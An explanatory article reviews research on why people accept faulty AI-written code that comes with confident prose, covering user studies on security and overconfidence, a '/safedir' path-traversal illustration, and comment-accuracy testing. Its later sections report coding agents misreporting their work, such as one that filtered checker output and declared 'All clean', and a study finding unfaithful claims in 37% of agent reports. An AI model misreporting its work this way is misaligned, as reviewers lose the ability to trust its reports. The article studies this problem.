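# Why reviewers accept wrong AI-generated code that comes with a confident explanation

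## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a programmer's description of a task in ordinary English into code. They usually add a few sentences on what the code does and why it works. Someone then has to decide whether to use the code, and people often decide badly. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an early controlled experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

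A reviewer is anyone who must decide whether code is correct before it is used. This includes colleagues who check finished code, and also the programmer who asked an AI to write it, who is the first reviewer and sometimes the only one.

The reviewer's decision matters more as AI writes more of the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Both companies sell the tools they are reporting on, and their figures are imprecise. Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió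 más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Pichai has since called his 75% figure "like meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences all the code Google touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

### What comes back with the code

A coding assistant answers one request at a time. Participants in the experiment by Perry and colleagues typed a request into one window, read the answer, and copied whatever they liked into their own solution. Some assistants offer a choice of answers. GitHub Copilot, for example, can list up to ten suggestions for the same gap in a program, and the user reads down the list until one looks right.

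A coding agent opens and edits files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then used agents that could write entire files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The reviewer may see the result only when the agent has finished.

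A reviewer of AI-written code receives the code along with prose about it. This prose includes comments, which are notes inside the code that the computer ignores, and a summary in the chat window or a written description attached to the proposed change. Often it also includes a claim that the bug is gone or that all tests pass. Here, an explanation means any of this prose that describes what the code does or why it is right. None of the prose changes what the program does when it runs, but it is much quicker to read than the code.

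The reviewer accepts the code, rejects it or asks for changes. In a company, accepting usually means merging the change into the code that everyone shares. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. The company now also has a Claude model review proposed changes before they are merged. It estimates that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

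### Right according to what?

Code can run without errors and still be wrong. Python stops with an error when it reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, such as dividing by zero or calling a function that does not exist, but it does not check whether the code does what the requester wanted. For example, a function that subtracts sales tax from a price instead of adding it can run without an error.

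To call that function wrong, a reviewer needs a specification of what the code is supposed to do, whether it is written down or exists only in the requester's mind. Requests in English are usually poor specifications. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a public collection of Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", and false otherwise. This wording seems to allow "aa_bb_cc", but the exercise's hidden reference solution and tests require exactly two runs of letters with one underscore between them, as in "aa_bb". A language model can easily produce a version that handles the simple cases but also accepts "aa_bb_cc". A reviewer who compares that version with the English sentence will find no error, because the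 sentence doesn't convey the requirement that the code violates.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. For the underscore function, one test feeds in "aa_bb_cc" and checks that the answer is false. Here "false" is the expected result, which software engineers call the test oracle. Whoever supplies the expected result decides what counts as right. If the model that misread the request also writes the test, it will probably put down "true" as the expected result, and then the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

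Fakhoury and colleagues therefore have the user decide. Their system proposes a test and asks whether it matches what the user wants. The user can answer yes, no, or "undefined", which is for inputs the function was never meant to handle. In one version, the user can also type in the correct output. Their example of an undefined case is a test that calls a square-root function on −4. A negative number violates the function's precondition (a requirement that its input must meet), so no expected result would make the test fair.

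Expected results can also be written into the program itself. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. For example, `assert price >= 0` halts a program if the price is negative. An assertion about a function's result is called a postcondition. A test covers only the input that somebody chose, while a postcondition checks every result the function returns. But a condition that is too strict halts a program that was working correctly, and one that is too lax lets wrong results through. Language models also write assertions and explain them, so a reviewer may have to judge the assertion as well as the code it checks.

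### An illustration: the "/safedir" function

One of the tasks Perry and colleagues set shows how a true description of code can support a false belief about it. Participants had to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, with one restriction: "Files outside of the directory "/safedir" should not be allowed to be accessed." A website might use a function like this to let people fetch their own documents but no other files on the server.

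The following answer is an illustration, written to show the problem, and so is the explanation that goes with it.

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The explanation reads: "It checks the prefix, so outside files cannot be opened."

The first half of that sentence is accurate. The function checks the opening characters of the path and refuses a path such as "/etc/passwd", which on Linux is the list of user accounts. The conclusion is false because two dots in a file path mean "go up one directory". The path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" begins with "/safedir", so the function passes it on to be opened. The operating system then goes into "/safedir", back up to the top of the disk, and into "/etc", where it reaches "passwd", a file outside the directory that the function was supposed to restrict access to.

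A reviewer who notices this may ask for a repair, and the obvious one is to work out the real location before checking it. Python's `realpath` function does this by removing the double dots and following symbolic links, which are files that point to another place on the disk and could lead out of "/safedir" without any dots.

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
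    if not real.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

Now "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd", and the function rejects it. An explanation could correctly state that the code resolves the path first and that the double-dot trick no longer works, but the function would still be wrong. If the disk also has a directory called "/safedir2", the path "/safedir2/x" is outside "/safedir" but starts with the same characters, so the function accepts it. Comparing against "/safedir/", with the closing slash, fixes this. Even then, if another program can swap a file for a link between the check and the opening, the function may open something it has not checked. Whether that matters depends on who else can write to the disk, which the one-sentence specification doesn't cover.

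The first version is close to what people in the experiment received. Perry and colleagues report that the assistant's answers frequently checked whether the path started with "/safedir" but typically did not resolve it first. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction not to open anything outside the directory. The assistant wrote a function that returns `None` when the path does not start with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. Participants without an assistant also made mistakes on this task, but less often.

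Perry and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it opened files in "/safedir", and graded its security separately. An answer was insecure if it stopped neither double dots nor symbolic links, and partially secure if it stopped only one of them. The prefix check is therefore both correct and insecure on their scale. They add that correctness and security were hard to separate because the restriction was part of the task's definition. A reviewer has less reason to separate them, since the function is wrong if it permits access to outside files that the specification forbids.

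Whether running the code would have helped depends on the inputs. Most people would first try a file inside the directory, expecting it to open, and then "/etc/passwd", expecting a refusal. The faulty first version passes both tests. A third test, which expects "/safedir/../etc/passwd" to be refused, exposes the fault, but only someone who already suspects the problem is likely to think of it. A postcondition could also miss the fault. In Python, an open file keeps the name the program used to open it, so an assertion that this name starts with "/safedir" would hold in the first version even while the program was reading "/etc/passwd".

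### Counting wrong acceptances

To compare reviewers, or to compare conditions under which they work, researchers need a number. The most direct one for this problem is the false acceptance rate: of the items that are in fact wrong, the share that reviewers accept as right. In symbols,

false acceptance rate = (wrong items accepted) ÷ (all wrong items).

The false acceptance rate is worth computing separately because the share of accepted code that is wrong also depends on how good the code was to begin with. In an invented example, a reviewer looks at 100 functions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so her false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Of the 81 functions she accepted, about 6% are wrong. If the model had produced more wrong functions, she would have accepted more of them with the same reviewing habits, and that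 6% would have been higher.

Now suppose that each function comes with a confident explanation, and the reviewer becomes more willing to accept any function. She accepts all 80 of the right functions and 9 of the wrong ones. Her overall accuracy is unchanged, since she judged 76 + 15 = 91 functions correctly before and judges 80 + 11 = 91 correctly now, but her false acceptance rate has risen from 25% to 45%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would show no effect from the explanations. For code that protects a directory or a bank account, the four extra wrong functions she accepts probably matter more than the four right ones she no longer rejects.

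The false acceptance rate can also mislead on its own. A reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of zero but is useless, so the rate needs to be read alongside the share of correct code that the reviewer accepts.

### Three effects to keep apart

A programmer typically works with an assistant, reads its explanation and runs the code within a few minutes. Any of these could contribute to wrong code being accepted, so the evidence is easy to misread unless a study varies one and holds the others constant.

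Having an assistant is the broadest of the three. Perry and colleagues measured its effect by giving the same tasks to 33 participants with an assistant and 14 without one. Everyone could search the web and run their code. A difference between the groups reflects everything the assistant changes, including flawed code that people would not have written themselves and web searches they no longer make. Skipped searches may have mattered on the "/safedir" task, because participants who solved it securely tended either to know already that the path needed resolving or to find out online. The experiment did not compare the same code with and without an explanation, so its results cannot show what explanations do.

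Measuring the effect of reading an explanation takes a different design. Reviewers judge the same code, some with the explanation and some without it, and researchers compare how much of the wrong code each group accepts. To measure the effect of running the code, researchers keep the code and the explanation fixed and vary whether reviewers can run the code or see test results. Who picked the inputs and who supplied the expected results also matter, since a reviewer who sees two passing tests on the first "/safedir" function has learned very little about whether it is safe.

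The best remedy depends on the main cause of the harm. If it is flawed code, a better model reduces the harm even if reviewers don't change how they work. If the explanation makes reviewers less careful, a better model may help less than expected because it may also write more convincing explanations, so changing or withholding the explanation is worth trying. If reviewers mainly fail to think of inputs that expose the bug, they need a person or tool to suggest inputs such as "/safedir/../etc/passwd".

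## Security mistakes and confidence among programmers who write with an assistant

Perry and colleagues used codex-davinci-002, a 2022 model from OpenAI's Codex line, so their results are for a tool that is now about four years old. They recruited 54 people from two large US universities and four companies, and analysed the 47 who passed a screening question and finished the study. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. Participants had up to two hours and were told at the start that the problems were security-related, which should, if anything, have made both groups more careful than they would be at work.

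The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague to grade. It asked for code to display a user's text in a browser window. For the other five, two researchers read every solution, listed all the mistakes and ranked them by severity. Two raters then graded each solution. Their agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

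The table shows the share of all participants whose answer had no security mistake and the most notable difference on each task. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Task | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without | Notable difference |
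|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% | Insecure answers: about half with the assistant, 14% without (p = 0.017) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | The fully secure share itself (p = 0.039) |
| Open files only in "/safedir" (Python) | 12% | 29% | More mishandled symbolic links with the assistant (p = 0.019) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection flaws: 36% with the assistant, 7% without (p = 0.041) |
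| Write an integer with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | More integer overflows with the assistant |

On the encryption task, assisted participants more often used trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. Experience did not always prevent mistakes. Participant 1010, who had programmed for 48 years and taken a security class, got a modern cipher from the assistant, but the code discarded the authentication tag, which lets a recipient detect tampering. He assumed the tag was unnecessary because the code did not return it, and he submitted the answer.

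In code that signed messages to prove who sent them, the usual fault was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant had picked. The documentation for such libraries often warns that they are insecure, but a programmer who never opens it won't see the warning. The database flaw, SQL injection, lets an attacker enter database commands in a field meant for a name. The assistant tended to insert the name directly into the text of the command, while the safe method passes the name separately.

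On the C task, however, the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly. No assisted participant wrote an answer to this task that was both fully secure and fully correct, so the 21% in the table is weak evidence of the assistant's value.

Two of the researchers also watched the screen recordings to see where each mistake came from. On the "/safedir" task, 73% of assisted participants mishandled symbolic links in a way that involved the assistant, and 15% did so without its involvement. Much of the harm therefore came from people keeping flawed code that the assistant supplied.

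### How sure they were

After each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". The assisted group's average was higher on all five tasks. Assisted participants also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code, and those who wrote insecure answers had trusted it more. Their average trust rating was 4.0 on the "/safedir" task, against 1.5 for those with secure answers, and 3.53 against 1.0 on the signing task.

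Some of these averages come from very few people. Only one assisted participant signed the message securely, so the 1.0 is one person's rating. The 1.5 comes from four people, or eight if it includes partially secure answers. Perry and colleagues also report that on the encryption task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their security at 3.5 on average, while unassisted participants with insecure answers averaged 2.0. There were only two people in the unassisted group, according to the paper's results table. The researchers report no significance test for any of the ratings.

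Security knowledge could lead programmers both to trust the assistant less and to write more secure code, so the link between trust and insecure code doesn't show that trust caused the insecurity. For example, a programmer who already knows about symbolic links can see that the suggested code ignores them, fix it, and rate the assistant as less trustworthy. Both the editing and copying data fit this explanation. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while those with it copied 7%.

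Participants' remarks suggest that they also trusted the assistant where they lacked knowledge. One who was weak in JavaScript said she "trusted the machine to know more than I did" about it. Another trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Both based their trust on the tool or on how its code looked. A third planned to trust the AI for the time being and test the code later. Two participants accepted flawed code that had passed their own tests.

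### How much weight the result can bear

The control group had 14 people, so each of them counts for 7 percentage points. On the signing task, one of the 33 assisted participants gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 in the control group. The published p = 0.039 comes from a test that is unreliable for counts this small. Fisher's exact test suits them better and gives about 0.07. Some of the gap on this task also reflects unfinished work, because 36% of assisted participants handed in no signing code that the raters could grade for security, compared with 14% of the control group.

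The database result has a different problem because Perry and colleagues report two conflicting figures for the unassisted group. In their text, 7% of the group (one person) had injection flaws. In their results table, 21% (three people) gave insecure answers, which they define for this task as answers open to SQL injection. Only the table's figure makes the group add up to 14. With three people instead of one, the same test gives p of about 0.3, so the difference is no longer significant.

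The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a secure answer change with the assistant while holding other things about the participant constant:

log(odds of a secure answer) = b₀ + b₁ × (has the assistant) + b₂ × (no security class) + b₃ × (not a student) + b₄ × (years of programming).

With all tasks pooled, b₁ was −0.63. This is an odds ratio of 0.53, so using the assistant was associated with roughly half the odds of a secure answer. Never having taken a security class had almost the same coefficient, −0.65. The p-value for the assistant was 0.056, just short of significance, and the coefficient's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.28 to 1.02, which ranges from severe harm to no harm. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person contributed several answers and the published model has no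 term for the individual.

The regression results are weaker when each task is tested separately. Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a small p-value by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that required the smallest of the five to fall below 0.01. The smallest was 0.018, for the encryption task, so none of the assistant's five effects was statistically significant after the correction.

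It is still reasonable to conclude that this model probably made this group's code less secure. Assisted participants wrote fewer fully secure answers on four of the five tasks, and in the recordings the flawed code came from the assistant. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and a claim about professionals would need other evidence, since only 15% of the participants were professionals.

### Code with little prose around it

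Codex-davinci-002 was a completion model, meaning it continued whatever text it received. A participant might type a comment describing a function, or the function's first line, and get the rest. Only 1% of prompts were questions. About 15% were instructions such as "write a function", and Perry and colleagues note that this form was unlike the model's training data. They mention ChatGPT only as an example of a more recent kind of assistant.

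The experiment did not compare code with and without explanations, and it probably involved few explanations. A participant who typed the start of a function mostly got code back. Some outputs may have contained comments, but the paper does not report how much prose participants saw. If anything, the experiment shows that programmers can become overconfident without a confident explanation next to the code.

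### A similar experiment that found little harm

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, ran a randomised trial with 58 students, 29 of whom had an assistant. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Programmers manage memory by hand in C, and small mistakes can become serious security holes. The shopping list was a linked list, in which each item stores the memory address of the next. The assistant used code-cushman-001, a smaller Codex model, and showed suggestions of at most 64 tokens, or a few lines of code, in grey text at the cursor.

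Three of the researchers then read every submission without knowing which group it came from, and spent 66 person-hours marking security bugs. They counted bugs per line of code and asked whether the assisted group was worse by more than a tolerable margin, which they set at 10%. This is a non-inferiority test, borrowed from medicine, where it serves to check that a treatment's side effects stay within bounds. The hypothesis to reject is

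assisted rate > 1.10 × control rate.

The researchers could reject the null hypothesis for severe bugs in functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for severe bugs in functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

The 10% is a limit the researchers chose in advance, but people often misread the result as a finding of 10% more bugs. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, says the study showed that suggestions cause "only 10% more security bugs". In the researchers' sample, the assisted group had fewer bugs per line on every version of the measure, and up to 22% fewer severe ones.

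The comparison depends on the measure, though. Assisted students wrote more lines, an average of 281 against 248 for unassisted students, and longer code lowers the rate of bugs per line. Per compiling function, assisted students had slightly more severe bugs, 2.21 against 2.09. By either measure the groups were close and both did very badly, with about two severe bugs per compiling function.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced each bug in the assisted group's code to its origin. Humans had written 60% of the lines and 63% of the bugs, so suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work. Students still accepted buggy suggestions. One common bug was storing a pointer to an item's name instead of a copy, which can make the program read memory it has already released. Of 24 assisted students whose code had this bug, 17 first got it from a suggestion. Even when a student introduced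 the bug, the model usually suggested it again later.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The participants are unlikely to explain the difference in results, since both experiments relied mainly on students. The tasks are a more likely explanation. Perry and colleagues found harm in Python and JavaScript, where a secure answer often depended on one choice, such as which library to use or how to pass data to a database. A programmer who accepts a finished function without searching the web may never learn that there was a choice. On their single C task, Perry and colleagues too found no clear harm.

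In C, a function can fail in many small ways, and both groups in *Lost at C* failed in most of them. Gustavo Sandoval makes this point four years after the study in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), where he writes that a high rate of bugs common to everyone can hide the difference between the groups. He adds that with a web application, where injection and login bugs dominate, "the answer could flip".

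The two experiments also involved different kinds of review. Students in the C trial saw a few lines at a time in the middle of their own functions, and they had two weeks and a set of tests. Participants in the other experiment often received a whole function and had about 11 to 14 minutes for most tasks. A design mistake may be easier to adopt when the design comes complete, but this is a guess because neither experiment varied the length of suggestions.

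The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The confidence interval around Perry and colleagues' pooled result narrowly includes no effect, and the C trial ruled out only an increase above 10%, on one task. An assistant would produce both sets of results if it did harm where security depends on knowing the right method but little harm where everyone makes the same mistakes. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), which tested 25 students and professionals on two larger C tasks, complicates this explanation a little. According to later summaries, using the assistant was associated with more secure code on the harder task and made no difference on the easier one.

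The C trial provides no evidence about confidence. Its exit questionnaire collected demographic information, and the results include no rating of how secure the students thought their code was.

### Professionals with chat assistants

Two experiments from 2026 measured both security and confidence, with newer models and mostly working programmers. They only partly repeat the 2022 pattern.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers on the freelancing site Upwork to write part of a small Python website with user accounts and a personal list of links. They analysed 159 developers in three equal groups, which used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They told all the developers to pay attention to security, and scored each working submission by giving it one point for each of five common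 vulnerabilities it avoided.

Average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.077), but it was in the opposite direction from the 2022 result. Only 10.5% of Gemini users left their code open to SQL injection, against 21% of the others. Insecure password storage fell from 40% to 19%. Nearly everyone, with or without Gemini, failed to protect the site against forged requests sent from other websites, and hardly anyone mentioned this afterwards.

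On a seven-point scale, participants rated the security of their own solutions at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. Confidence rose a little with the assistant, but so did the actual scores. Participants were confident with or without AI, even though their code avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities on average.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers each do one Java task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and participants could use its chat window. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder task was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Google data without knowing their password.

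With Copilot, 91% of participants got the OAuth program working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 45% in 62 minutes without it. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For instance, nobody's connection code checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server. Because every solution had a security flaw, the study couldn't have shown that Copilot makes insecure solutions more common, so its finding of no added harm is weaker than it sounds. But the researchers also counted individual flaws, and Copilot made no significant difference to those.

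Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The published percentages work out to 31 of 44 agreeing when they used Copilot and the same number when they didn't. Agreement was higher with Copilot on the OAuth task and lower on the connection task, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect. Since no solution was fully secure, the agreement rate of about 70% in both conditions is close to a false acceptance rate for people reviewing their own work.

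False confidence appears again with newer assistants, but it appears just as clearly without them. The evidence that an assistant adds to it comes mainly from the 2022 experiment, and neither 2026 experiment clearly supports it. The 2026 experiments also did not replicate the finding that assistants make code less secure, possibly because the models were better, the tasks were different, or the participants had more experience. They tested chat assistants rather than coding agents, and their models, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, are older than those programmers use in late 2026, so they can't settle how well reviewers do with current models or coding agents.

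The tendency not to ask about security did carry over. Everyone in the Copilot study knew that the researchers would grade security, yet only two of the 44 deliberately raised it in a prompt. One asked for a security review of working code, received sensible recommendations and left the code as it was. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that would trust any server's certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When he asked it to check again, it fixed the fault. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers. Security thinking moves from writing code to reviewing it, so security goes unconsidered if nobody raises it during review.

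To test how much a follow-up question would have helped, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practice. It corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated encryption standard, and added 42% of the missing certificate checks. On the OAuth task it never mentioned three of the flaws that every program had, so a reviewer who took its second answer to mean the code was now secure would still have been wrong.

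Unlike the Codex participants, people in both 2026 experiments could read prose about their code. Neither experiment withheld the prose from some of them for comparison, so its separate effect is unknown. Jost and colleagues asked Gemini users why they trusted its suggestions. Forty-one said they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources, 17 said the suggestions mostly worked, and 12 named the explanations. One of the 12 wrote that "Gemini explained the code properly and added comments to the code it generated". The same participant found an explanation about password hashing unconvincing, where the risk of trusting wrong code seemed very high. Participants may be mistaken about why they trusted the suggestions.

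## How an explanation of code can be wrong, and how often it is

An explanation can disagree with the code it describes, with the specification, or with both. Reviewers can spot some of these errors by reading the explanation, but they have to read or run the code to find others. In the invented examples that follow, an online shop asks for a function that charges £4 for delivery, with free delivery on orders of £50 or more.

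### Where the request, the code and the prose disagree

An explanation can match the code but not the request.

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 4
```

The request was for free shipping on orders of £50 or more, but the explanation reads, "Orders over £50 ship free; all others pay £4." The explanation describes the code accurately, and the code wrongly charges £4 for an order of exactly £50. A reviewer can catch this without reading the code by comparing the explanation with the request. Comparing the explanation with the code won't reveal the error, because they agree. Running the function on 50 gives 4, which looks wrong only to someone who knows that the answer should be 0.

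Real requests are often less clear about such points. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers, who counted misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases among the bugs that are hard to diagnose.

Now suppose the same function comes with the explanation "Orders of £50 or more ship free; smaller orders pay £4." This matches the request but not the code, so reading it gives the reviewer no reason to suspect a bug. To find the bug, she has to notice the `>` in the code or run the function on 50.

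*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still asked for 100 results at a time, overriding the new default.

The behavior requested, the behavior of the code and the behavior described in the explanation can also all differ. Suppose the shop wants the function to return `None` for a negative total, so the checkout page can show a message.

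```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4
```

The explanation reads "Raises an error if the total is negative," but the function returns 4 when given −5. A reviewer who remembers the request can tell from the explanation that something is wrong, but she needs to read or run the code to learn what it does. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) point out in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* that a developer who believes such a comment may later write code to handle an error that never occurs.

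Finally, an explanation can report checks that nobody made. Suppose an agent adds these tests and writes, "All tests pass, including the £50 boundary."

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(60) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 4
```

No test uses 50, which a reviewer can see by looking at the tests but not from the sentence alone. The reviewer can find out whether the agent ran the tests only from its log of commands, because running them now would only show whether they pass. The claim can be false even when the code is right, as this function is at £50.

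An explanation can also mislead by omission. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), which tests how the quality of explanations affects readers, defines this for comments on assertions by comparing the real assertion with a literal translation of the comment into an assertion. The comment is under-specified if the only mismatches are results that pass the translation but fail the real assertion. It is over-specified if the only mismatches are results that fail the translation but pass the real assertion.

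One of their functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The assertion checks that every returned element appears in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates. The under-specified comment leaves out the condition about duplicates. If both lists contain 1, the result [1, 1] fits the comment but fails the assertion. Every statement in the comment is true, so a reader who checks it phrase by phrase will find no error.

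### Why a model can explain code that does not work

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. When it explains code, that text includes the request and the code. If the model misread the request while writing the code, it may well repeat the misreading in the explanation. It may also restate the request as if the code fulfilled it. Writing the explanation doesn't run the code, so the explanation can be just as fluent when the code is faulty.

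Kang and colleagues gave models the text of a single Java method and asked for a comment. One comment said that the object the method returned included its start and end locations in the source code. The object had no such fields, but this was visible only in a different part of the program, which the model had not been given. Another comment contradicted code the model did have. It said the method raised an exception when a parameter was zero or negative, but the method returned "not a number".

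Agents can run code and work from its output, but this helps only if the output contains the relevant evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker but filtered the output to lines with the word "Checked". This left only a count of the files and the words "No fixes applied". The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

### Testing comments by running the code

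Kang and colleagues measured how often comments are wrong. They took 180 public methods from established Java projects, favouring those with the longest human-written comments, and had three models write a comment for each. One researcher checked each of the 540 comments against the human-written comment, the method and the other methods it called. A second researcher independently labelled a subset. The first researcher's labels matched the labels they finally agreed on in 87% of cases.

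In results from 2024, at least half of the comments from StarCoder, a third of those from GPT-3 and a fifth of those from GPT-4 contained one or more false statements about what the code did or was for. Developers have long since replaced these models. Methods that need long comments probably offer more chances to make a false statement.

The researchers tried nine existing ways of detecting the errors, including asking GPT-3 whether the comment and the code were consistent. None produced significantly different scores for accurate and inaccurate comments. They then built a procedure that turns the comment into tests:

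1. Collect the comment, the method's name and arguments, and enough information about the surrounding class to call the method. Leave out the method's body, so that the tests reflect the comment and not the code.
2. Ask a model to extract testable claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
3. Ask the model for three tests of each claim.
4. Insert the tests into the project's test suite and run them, ignoring any that do not compile.
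5. Score the comment by the number of tests that pass and fail.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability when it is inaccurate, with p₁ greater than p₂. If the tests are independent,

odds that the comment is accurate = prior odds × (p₁/p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^failures.

Taking logarithms and dropping the constants gives a score for ranking comments:

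score = passes − w × failures, where w = −log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) / log(p₁/p₂).

The paper prints the fraction for w upside down. If p₁ were 0.9 and p₂ were 0.6, each pass would multiply the odds by 1.5 and each failure by 0.25, so one failure would cancel out between three and four passes. The researchers set w to 100 in their main experiments, so one failure outweighs any plausible number of passes.

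In one study, GPT-3 wrote tests based on 141 code comments it had generated. Tests based on inaccurate comments passed less often than those based on accurate ones (p = 0.002). The researchers then excluded comments that were wrong only about the code's purpose or that mentioned something nonexistent, because tests are poorly suited to catching those errors. Among the remaining comments, rejecting those below a chosen test score would have removed only 46% of the inaccurate ones while keeping 72% of the accurate ones.

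The procedure also checks a comment only against the code, not against what the code is supposed to do. In the delivery example, "Orders over £50 ship free" would pass its tests. "Orders of £50 or more ship free" should fail one, and the procedure would then mark the comment as wrong even though the code needs fixing.

### Descriptions of proposed changes

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's shared code with a title and a description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents on how well the description matched the change. The score combined whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed (30%), whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned (40%), and whether the wording fit the type of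 task (30%). They flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched.

| Agent | Flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

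The 1.7% is best read as the rate of gross mismatches. When the researchers checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, 74% of its flags were correct, but it found only 55% of the clearly mismatched descriptions. The score cannot detect an error as small as `>` in place of `>=`.

The researchers judged by hand that 432 pull requests were partly or wholly mismatched. Of these, 45.4% described changes that the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Some were probably unfinished drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

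Overall, reviewers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others, which suggests that they notice bad descriptions. But much of that gap comes from Copilot, because reviewers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. They accepted 107 of the 172 flagged pull requests from the other four agents, or 62%. Some of those acceptances may have been correct, because a badly described change can still contain good code.

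*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents' descriptions resemble their code changes slightly more closely than humans' do, scoring 0.94 against 0.93 on a measure based on the language model CodeBERT. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because a CodeBERT measure was among the nine methods that failed to separate accurate from inaccurate comments in the study by Kang and colleagues.

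### What agents report about their own work

Yang and colleagues checked individual claims instead of scoring whole descriptions. They sampled work reports, one per session, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the agent's log up to that point, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

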